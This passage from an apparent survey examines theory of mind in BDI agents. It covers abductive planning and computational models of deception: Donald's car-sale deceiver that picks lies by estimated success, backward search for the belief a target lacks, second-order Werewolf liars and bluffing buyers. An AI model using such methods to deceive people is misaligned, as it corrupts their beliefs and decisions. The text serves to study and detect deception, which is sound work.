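Ben learns from his model of Ann's mind when he uses it to explain her behavior or to find out about the weather, and he acts on it when he uses it to influence her. Prediction can serve either purpose, though Ben usually predicts what Ann will do so that he can decide what to do himself.

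Ben can also learn from what Ann does not do. If she goes out without the umbrella, he can infer that she does not believe it is raining, though not that she believes it is dry. This deduction would be certain if the rule had no exceptions. Real plan rules do have exceptions, and Ann may have another plan for wet days, such as wearing a raincoat. If she does take the umbrella, Ben cannot be certain that she believes it is raining even if the rule has no exceptions, because she could have another reason to take it, such as returning it to a friend.

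Whether Ben wants to explain why Ann took her umbrella or get her to take it, he reasons back from that action to a belief that would lead to it. Influencing her takes more knowledge, because he has to know what would cause her to take the umbrella. Suppose she also wears boots when she believes it is raining. Ben can infer her belief from the boots, but handing her boots will not make her take the umbrella.

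Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, illustrate the same point with Harold, who wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck and wrongly thinks it is in the north car park. His friend Grace knows that it has moved to the south one. Harold uses the south door only when the truck is on that side, so when he uses it, he is probably going to the south car park. But if Grace urges him to use the south door, he will just walk round to the north. It works better to tell him to look out of the south window, where he can see the truck. Grace can predict what Harold will do in familiar situations by knowing which events go together, but to change what he does, she needs to know what causes it.

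Influencing someone also takes more computation than predicting them. To predict, an agent runs her model forwards from what she has observed. When she plans to influence someone, she often wants an outcome that would be unlikely if she did nothing, so she has to search through many possible interventions and compare them. In a second version of the story, Grace wants Harold to find the truck without revealing it to Luke, who shares their office. Knowing that only Harold wants a free T-shirt, she announces that there are some in the south car park, a plan nobody could find by looking up what usually leads people to a food truck.

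Ho and colleagues add that people often influence each other out of habit, without consulting any model of the other's mind. A BDI agent can do the same. If Ben has a stored plan to say "it's raining" whenever he wants the umbrella gone, he changes Ann's mind without representing it. He needs theory of mind when no stored plan fits, for instance because Ann no longer believes him about the weather.

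### When the other agent has to be right

Ben's route from the umbrella to the weather has four steps:

1. Ann took the umbrella. Ben observes this.
2. Ann believes it is raining. Ben infers this by abduction, using her plan rule.
3. If Ann believes it is raining, then it is raining. This is the reliability premise.
4. It is raining.

The third step has the form B_Ann p → p. This cannot be a general law in a logic of belief, but Ben assumes it only for one person, one subject and one occasion. He needs it only to reach the fourth step. If Ann mistook a window cleaner's hose for rain, Ben is still right that she believes it is raining.

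The second step has its own premise, that Ann acts on her beliefs as the rule describes. Either premise can fail while the other holds. A meteorologist may correctly expect rain and still forget her umbrella, and a careful person may act on a bad forecast.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two conclusions can be. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. With the blind up, Ann believes it is raining on 95% of wet days and 5% of dry ones. If Ben is sure that she believes it is raining, the probability of rain is

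0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

Now suppose the blind is down and Ann relies on a forecaster who predicts rain too often, so that on half of all dry days she believes it is raining. The same calculation then gives a probability of rain of about 0.45. Ben is as sure of Ann's belief as before, but he now knows much less about whether it is raining.

Ben needs to know how Ann's beliefs relate to the facts. Reliability is the most convenient relation, but if she were always wrong about the weather, he could learn just as much by concluding the opposite. In the deception model by Sarkadi and colleagues, the interrogator assigns a probability to its trust in the speaker and believes the opposite of the answer if that probability is below a threshold, 0.25 for a credulous interrogator and 0.75 for a sceptical one. This rule seems too strong for middling levels of trust. A sceptic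 who trusts the speaker at 0.5 has no good reason to believe either the answer or its opposite, and would do better to leave the question open.

Ben can influence Ann even if she is wrong, and if he lies to her, his plan depends on her being wrong. But she has to rely on him, at least if he intends to tell her about the rain, and so she has to accept the reliability premise about him.

### Deliberation and sensing

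Most BDI systems with a theory of mind have used it to choose actions, in the deliberation step. Belkaid and Sabouret's recruiter chooses questions based on how they will affect a candidate's feelings, and the deceiver in Sarkadi and colleagues' model chooses an answer based on what its target will conclude from it. Later work used theory of mind in the sensing step, so that an agent can treat its colleagues as extra sensors, as Ben does when he infers the weather from Ann's umbrella.

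This division largely matches what the systems are for, but it fits their history less well. By 2009 researchers were already working on mental state abduction, in which an observer infers an actor's beliefs and goals from its actions and plan rules. Agents built to choose actions also do some learning. For example, the virtual colleague described by Harbers et al. inferred a trainee's beliefs from his slow response to an alarm. Even in the deception model, the interrogator's task is to infer something it wants to know by combining the deceiver's answers with its existing beliefs, including those about the deceiver.

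The step of the cycle in which reasoning occurs is also an imperfect guide to its purpose. For example, a Jason programmer can call an abductive procedure from the body of a plan, so that the agent learns about the world while carrying out an intention. It is safer to classify reasoning by its result. The agent is learning if the result is a belief that it will keep only as long as it seems true, and deliberating if the result is something for it to do.

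### Planning as abduction

Although explaining and planning produce different results, an agent can use the same procedure for both. Here is part of what Ben knows:

```
takes(ann, umbrella)   :- believes(ann, raining).
believes(ann, raining) :- raining, raised(blind).
believes(ann, raining) :- told(ann, raining).
```

Suppose Ben sees Ann take the umbrella and wonders why. The observation is `takes(ann, umbrella)`, and the abducibles are `raining`, `raised(blind)` and `told(ann, raining)`. Working backwards, he finds two minimal explanations. Either it is raining and the blind is up, or somebody told her it was raining.

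Now suppose Ann has not taken the umbrella and Ben wants her to. He starts from the same statement, `takes(ann, umbrella)`, but now as a goal. The abducibles are now the things he can bring about, `raised(blind)` and `told(ann, raining)`. He cannot make it rain, so `raining` is no longer an abducible, and he can use it only if he already believes it. On a wet day he again finds two solutions, raising the blind or telling her that it is raining, but on a dry day his only solution is to lie to her that it is raining. To keep him honest, his designer can add an integrity constraint that forbids telling Ann it is raining when it is not, but he will then find no plan on dry days.

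Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Assumption-based Reasoning*, lecture slides for their artificial intelligence textbook, apply the usual definition of an abductive explanation to both what they call recognition tasks, where the statement to be explained is an observation, and design tasks, where it is a goal. When there are several solutions, a designer can choose any of them, but someone trying to recognise what is the case cannot, because the facts are already fixed. For example, a doctor may choose between two treatments that would both work, but she may not choose which disease the patient has.

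A good explanation therefore has to be true, whereas a plan only has to be something the agent can make true. If Ben assumes `raised(blind)` as part of a plan, the statement is false at first, and he makes it true by raising the blind. If he assumes it as part of an explanation and it is false, nothing he does afterwards can make the explanation right. He should prefer the more probable of two explanations and the easier or safer of two plans. If he cannot decide between two explanations, he can believe that one or the other holds, but he cannot carry out "raise the blind or tell her" without picking one.

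A plan also has to consist of actions that the agent knows how to pick out. Stone (1998), in *Abductive Planning with Sensing*, explains this with a standard puzzle. One of two packages is a bomb, and a robot can defuse it by dunking it in water. "Dunk whichever package is the bomb" would achieve the goal with one action, but the robot cannot follow that instruction, because it does not know which package to pick up. It has to dunk both. Leaving out the timing and writing K for "the robot knows that", the difference is one of order:

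- K ∃a (a achieves the goal). The robot knows that some action would work.
- ∃a K (a achieves the goal). There is a particular action that the robot knows would work.

Only the second gives the robot a plan. The first is like Ben knowing that somebody must have told Ann about the rain, but not who. That is an acceptable explanation, but the robot could not use it as an instruction.

Planning by abduction also works as a computing method. In *An Abductive Event Calculus Planner*, Shanahan applied abductive logic programming to the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about how events change what is true. The computation closely mirrored that of a hand-coded partial-order planner, which fixes the order of two actions only when it matters. BDI agents seldom build plans this way, because they normally choose plans from a library. They can also search forwards, simulating Ann's reaction to each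 thing they could say and keeping whatever produces the reaction they want. The deceiver in the model by Sarkadi and colleagues does this.

### BOID* and reasoning from ends

An agent that uses abduction in deliberation must not confuse what it wants with what it has observed. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) propose BOID*, an architecture that keeps the two apart. It extends BOID, an earlier design named after beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. BOID uses default rules to reason forwards from observed facts. These rules have the form "if a holds and nothing contradicts b, then believe (or intend, or desire) b". BOID* adds rules that the agent applies from an end it has in view, of the form "in order to achieve a, b is needed".

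In their main example, an agent wants dinner. To have dinner it needs to buy pasta, and to buy pasta it needs to go to the supermarket. The chain starts from the desire for dinner, for which the agent needs no further reason, and ends at something it can do now. The agent then turns the chain round into three intentions:

- go to the supermarket
- if at the supermarket, buy pasta
- if it has bought pasta, have dinner

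It reasons backwards to find the plan and forwards to carry it out.

The separation matters most in an example that Pandžić and colleagues take from the philosopher Richmond Thomason. An agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes it can have some only if the café has it. If the program treats the desire and the belief as default rules, it first concludes from the desire that it will have decaf, and then that the café has some, so a desire has produced a belief about the café. In BOID*, the desire yields only a conditional intention to have decaf if there is any. If the agent firmly believes there is none, it intends not to have decaf.

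The rule about the café is sound, but the mistake is to apply it to a wish as if the wish were an observation. If the agent saw another customer drinking decaf, it could rightly conclude that the café had some. Pandžić and colleagues call this a difference in "direction of fit", an idea they trace to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A belief should fit the world, while someone with a desire tries to make the world fit the desire. Intentions involve both, because the agent means to change the world but has to start from the world as it is.

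Considering the ends its goals serve also gives an agent a reason to rank one goal above another. For example, an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch passes a drowning child on the way. The original BOID could be told to rank rescue above lunch, but without a stated reason. A BOID* agent traces helping the child back to saving a life, and meeting the friend back to keeping a promise. It ranks saving a life higher, so it adopts the intention to help and reduces the priority of lunch to zero.

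Pandžić and colleagues support the design with definitions and worked examples but do not report an implementation. They also use "abductive" loosely. Going to the supermarket normally leads to buying pasta, so inferring the trip from the purchase is abduction in the usual sense. But the availability of decaf is a precondition for drinking it and would not by itself explain why someone drank it.

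BOID* agents do not model other minds, but one could apply the scheme to Ben. He wants the umbrella gone, so he needs Ann to take it. For that she has to believe it is raining, so he has to tell her that it is. Ben would be engaging in wishful thinking if he concluded that Ann already believes it is raining just because he wants her to take the umbrella.

### Cases that mix acting and learning

Suppose Ben asks Ann whether it is raining. He decides to ask during deliberation, when he uses his model of her to judge that she knows the answer and will give it. He then receives her answer through sensing and has to decide whether to believe it. Stone's formalism covers such plans. If the robot with the two packages has a bomb detector, it can plan to use the detector and then dunk the package it has identified as the bomb. It cannot yet say which package it will dunk, but it knows that it will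 be able to after using the detector.

Ben alternates between acting and learning when he asks Ann about the rain, but each assumption still belongs to one or the other. He can make "I ask Ann" true himself, while "Ann knows whether it is raining" and "she will answer honestly" must already be true or become true without his action. He didn't need the honesty premise when he relied on her umbrella, but he needs it now because an answer can be insincere as well as mistaken. An umbrella can also mislead him if Ann knows he is watching and takes it so that he will see it, and some actions, such as hints in a card game, are meant to be interpreted.

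Provoking a reaction combines acting on a model and learning from it more closely. Suppose Ben wants to find out whether Ann believes it is raining without asking her. He could mention that he might eat lunch in the park. He predicts that she will object if she believes it is raining and say nothing otherwise, so he can infer her belief from her reaction. Asking "Shall we eat at one?" would not help, because he predicts the same reaction either way. Ben uses forward prediction to choose an action that will make a later backward inference possible. Unlike someone trying to influence Ann, he does not mind which reaction he gets, but he must avoid creating the belief he is testing for. If he said "Don't get wet", he might convince her that it is raining, and he could not then infer from her reaction what she believed before.

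An agent can also plan such checks without any theory of mind. In *Reasoning about abductive inferences in BDI agents*, Sousa Lopes, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues consider a gold-processing plant where sensors fail and a BDI agent knows only that some processes are running and others are not. The agent abduces what the other processes must be doing, then forms intentions to check its hypotheses, starting with those on which most depends. The paper calls this measure "criticality" and computes it by adding, for each conclusion drawn directly from a hypothesis, one plus that conclusion's own criticality. A hypothesis that supports two conclusions, one of which supports a third, scores (1 + 1) + (1 + 0) = 3. The paper gives a worked example but no performance results. The method would suit Ben if he had cancelled a picnic and rearranged his afternoon because he saw one umbrella.

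Prediction becomes hard to classify when agents coordinate. Ann and Ben are walking to the station together, and one umbrella will cover them both. If Ben predicts that Ann will bring hers, he can leave his behind. He makes this prediction in order to act, not to explain anything she has done or to change her mind, but like an explanation it has to be true. This works as long as Ann decides without thinking about him. If she is also predicting what he will do, each may expect the other to bring an umbrella, and both will get wet. Ben can prevent this by picking up his umbrella where she can see it, but that changes her beliefs and therefore the behaviour he was trying to predict.

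An agent that both influences others and learns from them also has to remember what it has told them. Suppose Ben tells Ann that it is raining, without having checked, and she then takes the umbrella. His remark fully explains her action, so her action is not evidence of rain. If Ben's program keeps no record of the remark, he may conclude that she saw the rain through the window and treat his own guess as independently confirmed.

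## Choosing what to say in order to deceive

To get rid of the umbrella on a dry day, Ben only had to tell Ann that it was raining. He knew one of her plan rules, and she had no reason to doubt him. Deception is harder when it depends on a conclusion that the listener has to draw, because the deceiver must predict that conclusion. It is harder still when the listener is suspicious. Sarkadi and colleagues' example of a car sale involves both difficulties. Donald, a dealer, wants to sell a BMW that he knows is unsafe. Ivan will buy it if he believes it is safe.

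### Lying, bullshitting and deceiving

If Donald says the BMW is safe, he is lying. If he had no idea whether it was safe but said it was anyway, he would be bullshitting, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes as making statements without regard for whether they are true. He could also say, truthfully, that a mechanic inspected the car last week, and leave out that the mechanic found faulty brakes. He would still be deceiving Ivan if he said this to make him conclude that the car is safe.

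In 2018 Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues programmed a BDI agent in Jason that could choose between lying, bullshitting and deceiving. The speaker's beliefs are mostly enough to tell the three apart. Let p be what the speaker says and q what the listener concludes from it.

| Act | Speaker's view of p | Speaker's view of q |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Believes p is false | Any, or none |
| Bullshitting | Believes neither p nor ¬p | Any, or none |
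| Deceiving | Any, or none | Believes q is false and wants the listener to believe it |

The rows overlap, since a speaker can lie or bullshit in order to deceive. Only the last row requires the speaker to have some idea of what the listener will infer. The second row is narrower than Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, because his bullshitter may know the truth but not care about it, and a belief base doesn't represent that indifference.

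Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, also treats lying as giving false information and deceiving as giving whatever information leads to a false conclusion. Bridewell and Isaac (2011), in *Recognizing Deception*, adopt a different definition, under which a lie must be false, be intended to deceive, and leave the listener misinformed. By that standard, Donald has not lied if Ivan sees through him.

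### How Donald chooses his answer

The 2018 agent worked under complete certainty and did not simulate its target's reasoning. Sarkadi and colleagues dropped the assumption of certainty a year later. They define deception as the intention to make another agent believe something the deceiver believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal, which for Donald is the sale.

They set three preconditions for a deceptive exchange:

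1. *Ivan knows that he lacks some information.* This is why he asks about the BMW, but Sarkadi and colleagues do not insist on the condition, since Donald could volunteer the information.
2. *Ivan has not thought of the conclusion that Donald wants him to reach.* If he already believed it, Donald could not cause him to believe it. If he believed the opposite, he would have to decide which belief to give up, and the model does not cover that.
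3. *Donald has a theory of mind of Ivan.* If Donald answered at random and Ivan happened to draw a false conclusion, that would not count as deception.

Donald's model of Ivan sits in his own belief base, as `believes` entries. With `buy(bmw)` for "the BMW is worth buying", he starts with these:

```
~safe(bmw).
~buy(bmw).
believes(ivan, inference(buy(bmw), safe(bmw))).
```

When Ivan asks whether the car is safe, Donald goes through the answers he could give.

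1. He picks an answer, such as "It is safe", and imagines giving it.
2. He adds `safe(bmw)` to his model of Ivan, assuming for the moment that Ivan will believe it.
3. He checks whether the enlarged model entails the belief he wants Ivan to have, `buy(bmw)`.
4. If it does, he estimates his chance of success and compares it with a threshold.
5. If the estimate reaches the threshold, he gives that answer. If no answer passes both tests, he picks one that would not produce the belief he wants. In the car sale, the only such answer is the truth.

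The estimate is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

estimated success = trust × skill × confidence

Trust is how far Ivan believes what Donald tells him, skill is how well Donald can judge that trust, and confidence is how sure Donald is of his model of Ivan. Sarkadi and colleagues took the first two from Interpersonal Deception Theory, a psychological account of how people deceive each other in conversation, and added the third. A reckless deceiver attempts the deception if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75.

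Ivan asks Donald because he does not know the answer and thinks that Donald does. When Donald answers, Ivan applies the trust threshold described earlier (0.25 if he is credulous, 0.75 if he is sceptical) and adds either the answer or its negation to his beliefs. He then looks for new conclusions that follow from his updated beliefs. If he now believes that the car is safe, he concludes that it is worth buying.

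Suppose trust, skill and confidence are all 0.8. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, which is enough for a reckless Donald, so he says that the car is safe. Ivan is sceptical, but his trust of 0.8 is above even the sceptic's threshold, so he believes Donald and decides to buy.

### When the truth sells the car

Sarkadi and colleagues also work through a case in which trust is 0.4, while skill and confidence stay at 0.8. The estimate falls to 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26. A reckless Donald still lies, because the estimate is just above his threshold, but a cautious Donald tells the truth.

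| | Credulous Ivan | Sceptical Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless Donald says "It is safe" | Believes him and buys | Believes it is unsafe and does not buy |
| Cautious Donald says "It is not safe" | Believes him and does not buy | Believes it is safe and buys |

The seller fails to sell the car to a sceptical buyer by lying, but succeeds by telling the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception" and consider it their most significant result. They argue that sceptical agents can end up misleading themselves and giving the deceiver what he wanted without any sacrifice on his part.

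Sarkadi and colleagues tabulate sixteen cases, covering every combination of the two deceivers, the two targets, and high or low values of trust and estimated success. Three of these cannot occur because the estimate can never exceed the trust. Ivan ends up with the false belief in eight of the other thirteen, and in four of those eight Donald told him the truth. Even a credulous Ivan forms the false belief after being told the truth if his trust falls below 0.25.

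A dealer who noticed the pattern could deliberately mislead a sceptical buyer by telling him the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues say that this would take a higher order of theory of mind than their agents have. But a simpler dealer could do it with a rule that Ivan believes the opposite of whatever Donald tells him, which is much like the facts Donald already stores about how Ivan draws conclusions. Donald misses the opportunity because his simulation always assumes that Ivan believes the answer, and he accounts for distrust only afterwards, with a number that lowers the estimate.

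### Working backwards from the false belief

The procedure above runs forwards, from each possible answer to its effect on Ivan. Sarkadi and colleagues also give their agents a way to reason backwards. Donald starts from the belief he wants Ivan to hold, looks for an inference by which Ivan would reach it, and identifies the belief that Ivan is missing. The rule in Jason, with the variables renamed, is:

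```
implies(believes(A, P), believes(A, Q)) :- believes(A, inference(Q, P)).
```

If A would conclude Q from P, then getting A to believe P would get A to believe Q. Donald can use this rule without supposing that Ivan already believes P.

This is abduction used for planning, as when Ben worked back from the umbrella to the blind. The statement to derive is `believes(ivan, buy(bmw))`, the background theory is Donald's model of Ivan, and the abducibles are the beliefs that Donald could give Ivan by telling him something. A slightly richer model shows what the method can find:

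```
believes(ivan, inference(buy(bmw),  safe(bmw))).
believes(ivan, inference(safe(bmw), inspected(bmw))).
believes(ivan, inference(buy(bmw),  bargain(bmw))).
believes(ivan, ~bargain(bmw)).
```

Donald works backwards from the sale and finds that he could say the car is safe, that a mechanic has inspected it, or that it is a bargain. Ivan has compared prices, so an integrity constraint against contradicting what he already believes rules out calling it a bargain. Of the other two claims, the one about safety is a lie and the one about the inspection is true. The search does not distinguish between them because it ignores Donald's own opinion of the car. An honest dealer with a safe BMW could run the same search to find the most persuasive true thing to say.

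When Donald has only two possible answers, it makes little difference whether he reasons forwards or backwards. If he could say hundreds of things, a forward search would have to try them all, including remarks about the colour of the seats, whereas a backward search would consider only statements connected to the sale. The idea predates this model, as Sarkadi's survey of the field lists 2011 work by Chiaki Sakama that used abductive reasoning for deception.

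### Problems with the model

Sarkadi and colleagues define deception by its intention, so "unintended deception" is an odd name. The cautious Donald considered deceiving Ivan, decided against it, and told the truth. The case counts as deception only because they define *successful* deception separately, by its outcome, and Ivan ends up with a belief that Donald thinks is false and wants him to have.

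Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, offer a way to check whether the intention was there. On their account, a speaker deceives a target about a statement if three things hold:

- the speaker intends to bring about the target's decision;
- the target believes the statement, and it is false;
- the speaker does not believe it.

A speaker intends an effect if they chose what to say in order to produce it, and so would have chosen differently had the effect already been in place. If Ivan had already decided to buy, the cautious Donald would still have had no reason to lie and would have given the same truthful answer. He therefore did not give that answer in order to make the sale, and he did not deceive Ivan. Ward and colleagues exclude a similar case, in which one submarine correctly reports the position of a minefield to another but noise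 garbles the message, much as Ivan's distrust distorts what he takes from Donald's answer.

Their account also casts doubt on the third precondition, that a deceiver must have a theory of mind, because they infer beliefs and intentions from behaviour alone. They illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and can defend its position or retreat. Its commander gains 2 points if the enemy does not attack, and 1 point for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one. The enemy cannot see how strong the army is, and gains 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. If the commander always defends, the enemy does best to leave a defending army alone, since the army will be strong nine times out of ten. A commander who defends with a weak army then gets 2 points, instead of the 1 he would get by retreating and being attacked. He deceives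 the enemy, but a program could learn to play this way by trial and error without representing the enemy's beliefs. The precondition therefore fits agents that plan their deceptions, as BDI agents do, better than it fits deception in general.

The strange result about sceptical buyers depends on the rule that a distrustful listener believes the opposite of what he is told. If he suspended judgment instead, all four cases in which the truth misleads him would disappear.

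Ivan could do better still by considering what Donald stands to gain. A dealer has no obvious reason to call his own car unsafe, so the admission should be easier to believe than the sales talk. Suppose that half of Donald's cars are unsafe. He admits it for 20% of the unsafe ones, and by mistake calls 1% of the safe ones unsafe. If he says a car is unsafe, the probability that it really is unsafe is

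0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.95.

If Donald says a car is safe, the probability that it is safe is only about 0.55, barely more than before he spoke. A buyer who distrusts him should therefore learn almost nothing when he praises a car and a great deal when he criticises one. A single trust value for both answers cannot represent this difference.

The estimate of success is also flawed because multiplying the three numbers treats them as independent, and they may well not be. A dealer who knows a customer well is likely to be both better at judging the customer's trust and surer of how the customer thinks. If the numbers 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 are the probabilities of three events that must all occur, their joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, depending on how the events are related. The reckless threshold of 0.25 lies inside that range, so whether Donald lies depends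 on the assumption of independence.

Skill also probably should not be a multiplier at all. A dealer who reads people badly ought to be unsure how much Ivan trusts him, but the formula always makes him pessimistic. A dealer with a skill of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.8 would estimate his chances at 0.24 even if Ivan trusted him completely, so he would not try a lie that was bound to work.

The estimate also does not depend on what Donald says. "It is safe" and "It is the safest car ever built" get the same figure, so Donald cannot weigh what he would gain from a lie against how plausible it is. People seem to be more discriminating. *Designing good deception* argues that good liars balance the two, on the assumption that the other person is also reasoning rationally.

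Sarkadi and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They do not explain how an agent would arrive at its values for trust, skill and confidence, because they wanted to show only that deception can be modelled once those values are available. Their implementation in Jason shows that a BDI agent can run the procedure. But they obtained their results by working through the possible cases by hand, and the results follow from the rules and thresholds they chose, so they are not evidence about how often real agents, or people, would deceive each other.

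### Asking why the speaker said it

Ivan considers how much he trusts Donald, but he never asks why Donald gave his answer. An agent that asks this learns by abduction, looking for beliefs and goals that would explain the speaker's remark. One explanation is that the speaker believes what he said, and another is that he wants the listener to believe it.

Bridewell and Isaac show how this could work in an emergency department. A patient complains of a terrible headache. The physician suggests Tylenol, but the patient says he is allergic to it and that Vicodin really helped last time. Vicodin combines hydrocodone, a controlled narcotic, with acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, so someone allergic to Tylenol should not have done well on Vicodin.

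A naive physician adds each of the patient's statements to her own beliefs. She soon derives that he is allergic to Vicodin, which conflicts with his report that it worked. She might offer ibuprofen to be safe, but nothing in her belief base suggests that he was lying.

A sceptical physician stores the same statements differently. Her memory has a compartment for the patient, and inside it a further one for what he wants *her* to believe. When he says that he has a headache, she records

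(B Patient (G (B Physician (has-headache Patient))))

where B stands for "believes" and G for "has the goal". The patient wants the physician to believe that he has a headache. She can record this without deciding whether he has one. She then imagines holding all the beliefs that he wants her to hold, and works out what she would do. She would give him Vicodin, and this suggests why he might have said what he did.

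The patient might also be mistaken about his allergy, and the physician could suspect this if his records showed that he had taken acetaminophen without trouble. To distinguish a mistake from a lie, she needs to consider his motives. In a later essay, *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac argue that an agent unable to represent ulterior motives could not make this distinction, and so would not know whether to challenge the speaker or educate him. If no ulterior motive is apparent, asking for clarification should usually settle the disagreement.

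The physician may be able to respond sensibly knowing only that there is some hidden motive, without identifying it. Bridewell and Isaac describe a mother who has invented illnesses for her healthy daughter for years and presses doctors for more tests. Doctors often cannot discover why a parent does this, and a false accusation would do serious harm. The framework also allows a physician to trust a patient at first and become sceptical after detecting a lie. Bridewell and Isaac's examples are hypothetical conversations, so they show that the framework can represent a suspicion, but not how often the suspicion would be right.

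Sarkadi's 2024 paper extends the idea from one conversation to whole societies of people and machines. He proposes a framework called DAMAS, in which software agents with models of each other's minds would help intelligence analysts explain possible deceptions. Analysts already compare competing hypotheses by hand, but this is slow and mentally demanding. DAMAS would generate rival stories about who knew and wanted what, tie the parts of each story to the evidence, and help the analyst select the story that explains the evidence best. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which goes beyond simple abduction by also choosing between the explanations.

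In the car sale, Donald's assurance that the BMW is safe has at least three explanations. The car may be safe, Donald may wrongly believe that it is, or he may know that it isn't and want the sale. If he then refuses to let Ivan's own mechanic look at it, the third explanation accounts for the refusal much better than the other two. Comparing explanations in this way avoids relying on outward signs such as fleeting facial expressions, which, Sarkadi reports, help people detect deception only slightly better than chance. But DAMAS is so far only a proposal, and nobody can yet say how well it would work.

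A clever deceiver will expect questions about his motives and prepare for them. Sarkadi describes how interrogators can deceive too, by pretending to know something already so that a suspect will let slip or confirm the rest. He cites studies in which interrogators trained in such methods detected deception more successfully.

### When each side models the other

Alon, Barnby and colleagues divide deception into two tasks, creating false beliefs and hiding one's real intentions. Donald, the deceiver in Sarkadi and colleagues' work, attempts only the first. To hide his intentions, he would have to consider what Ivan thinks Donald intends, which takes second-order theory of mind.

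In *Lie to Me*, Dias, Reis and Paiva (2013) tested whether the extra order of theory of mind helps. They built BDI agents that can nest models of other agents to any depth, where each model is a simplified copy of the agent itself. The agents played a version of the party game Mafia, also known as Werewolf. One player is secretly a werewolf and the other four are his victims. The victims try to identify him, while he eliminates them and tries to stay hidden until they no longer outnumber him.

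Both versions of the werewolf knew the rules by which victims form suspicions and could simulate them. The first-order version could work out whom each victim suspected. It tried to eliminate those who suspected it and direct suspicion towards someone nobody had yet accused. The second-order version could also work out what the victims thought about each other's suspicions and about the werewolf's. It followed a common strategy among human players, trying to avoid attention and appear to be thinking along the same lines as everyone else.

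Each version played ten games. The first-order werewolf lost all ten, and the second-order one won two and survived 0.6 turns longer on average. Dias and colleagues call these results initial, and the evidence is weak. If the two versions were equally good and won two games between them, both wins would go to the second-order version about 24% of the time. The versions also used different hand-written strategies, and lying low may be better than eliminating one's accusers regardless of the order of theory of mind.

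The werewolf's victims never learn to allow for his tricks. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the target of the deception also adapts. Their agents maximise expected reward rather than following a BDI design, and they use an interactive decision model in which each agent reasons about how the other will decide.

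A buyer and a seller go through three stages. First, the buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining what the fruit is worth to him minus the distance he walked. The seller sees his choice and the distances, but does not know what each fruit is worth to him. Next, the seller sets a price for each fruit. Finally, the buyer buys one fruit and gains what it is worth to him minus its price, while the seller earns the price. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

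Alon and colleagues compared five agents, each of which assumes that the other is exactly one level below it.

| Level | Agent | How it reasons | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Ignores the seller | Takes whichever fruit is better value now |
| 0 | Seller | Assumes a level −1 buyer | Takes the choice at face value |
| 1 | Buyer | Assumes a level 0 seller | Bluffs to get a lower price |
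| 2 | Seller | Assumes a level 1 buyer | Discounts choices that a bluffer would make |
| 3 | Buyer | Assumes a level 2 seller | Finds little room left to bluff |

The level −1 buyer takes the apple when its value minus its distance is greater than the orange's value minus its distance. Because the two values add up to 10, and so do the two distances, he takes the apple exactly when its value to him is greater than its distance. If he walks 8 steps to get it, the seller can infer that it is worth at least 8 to him and charge just under 8.

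The level 1 buyer exploits this inference. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and he values them at 0.5 and 9.5. (These figures leave out the randomness in how Alon and colleagues' buyers choose.) If he goes straight to the orange, he gains 9.5 − 9 = 0.5. But the seller then knows that he loves oranges and charges nearly 9, so he gains only about 0.5 when he buys one, for a total of about 1. If he eats the nearby apple instead, he loses 0.5. The seller concludes only that the apple is probably worth more than 1 to him, and prices both fruits at around 5. He then buys the orange and gains about 4.5, for a total of about 4.

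The level 1 buyer also bluffs more subtly. When the apple is 7 steps away, he is more likely than not to choose it only if it is worth more than about 7.5 to him, instead of 7. The level 0 seller therefore underestimates how much he likes apples and sells them too cheaply.

The level 2 seller knows that a bluffer will take a very close apple whatever he prefers, so she ignores that choice when setting her prices. If the buyer walks a long way to the apple, she treats that as strong evidence that he likes it, because a bluffer would have taken the nearby orange. She weighs each choice by how likely different kinds of buyer are to make it, rather than reversing what she sees as the sceptical Ivan does. This is close to a probabilistic version of the abductive questioning that Ivan omits.

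Against such a seller, the level 3 buyer can manage only minor deceptions, mostly when the two fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefit of adding levels plateaus, at least in settings like this one. The computation required keeps growing, because by their account an agent at level k that allows for M possible models of the other agent has to solve on the order of M^k decision problems.

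In a larger population the contest may last longer. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) introduces the Evolutionary Deception Game, a simulated society in which some agents deceive, others investigate deception, and agents of both kinds have different levels of theory of mind. As successful strategies spread, the two sides enter a cycle of dominance, and investigators must be one level higher than the deceivers to dominate them. The size of the population and the way agents learn from each other also affect which strategies prevail. One extra level is also enough for the defender in the fruit market, where the level 2 seller largely neutralises the level 1 buyer. But escalation in that market nearly stops at the next step, because a buyer who bluffs has to eat fruit he does not want and gains little from it when the seller is sceptical.

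An agent can also be too suspicious. The level 2 seller always assumes that she faces a bluffer, so she distrusts the choices of even a buyer who takes the fruit he likes. Alon and colleagues had studied a related repeated game, in which agents with misplaced high levels of theory of mind stopped trusting each other and so lost reward.

The buyer deceives and the seller doubts him, though neither was programmed to do so. Alon and colleagues attribute both behaviors to the combination of theory of mind and conflicting interests. The interests conflict because each unit the seller adds to the price reduces the buyer's gain by one unit. If the seller instead earned more by stocking the fruit the buyer prefers, the same buyer, with the same model of her mind, would do better to show her what he likes.

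## Choosing what to say in order to explain

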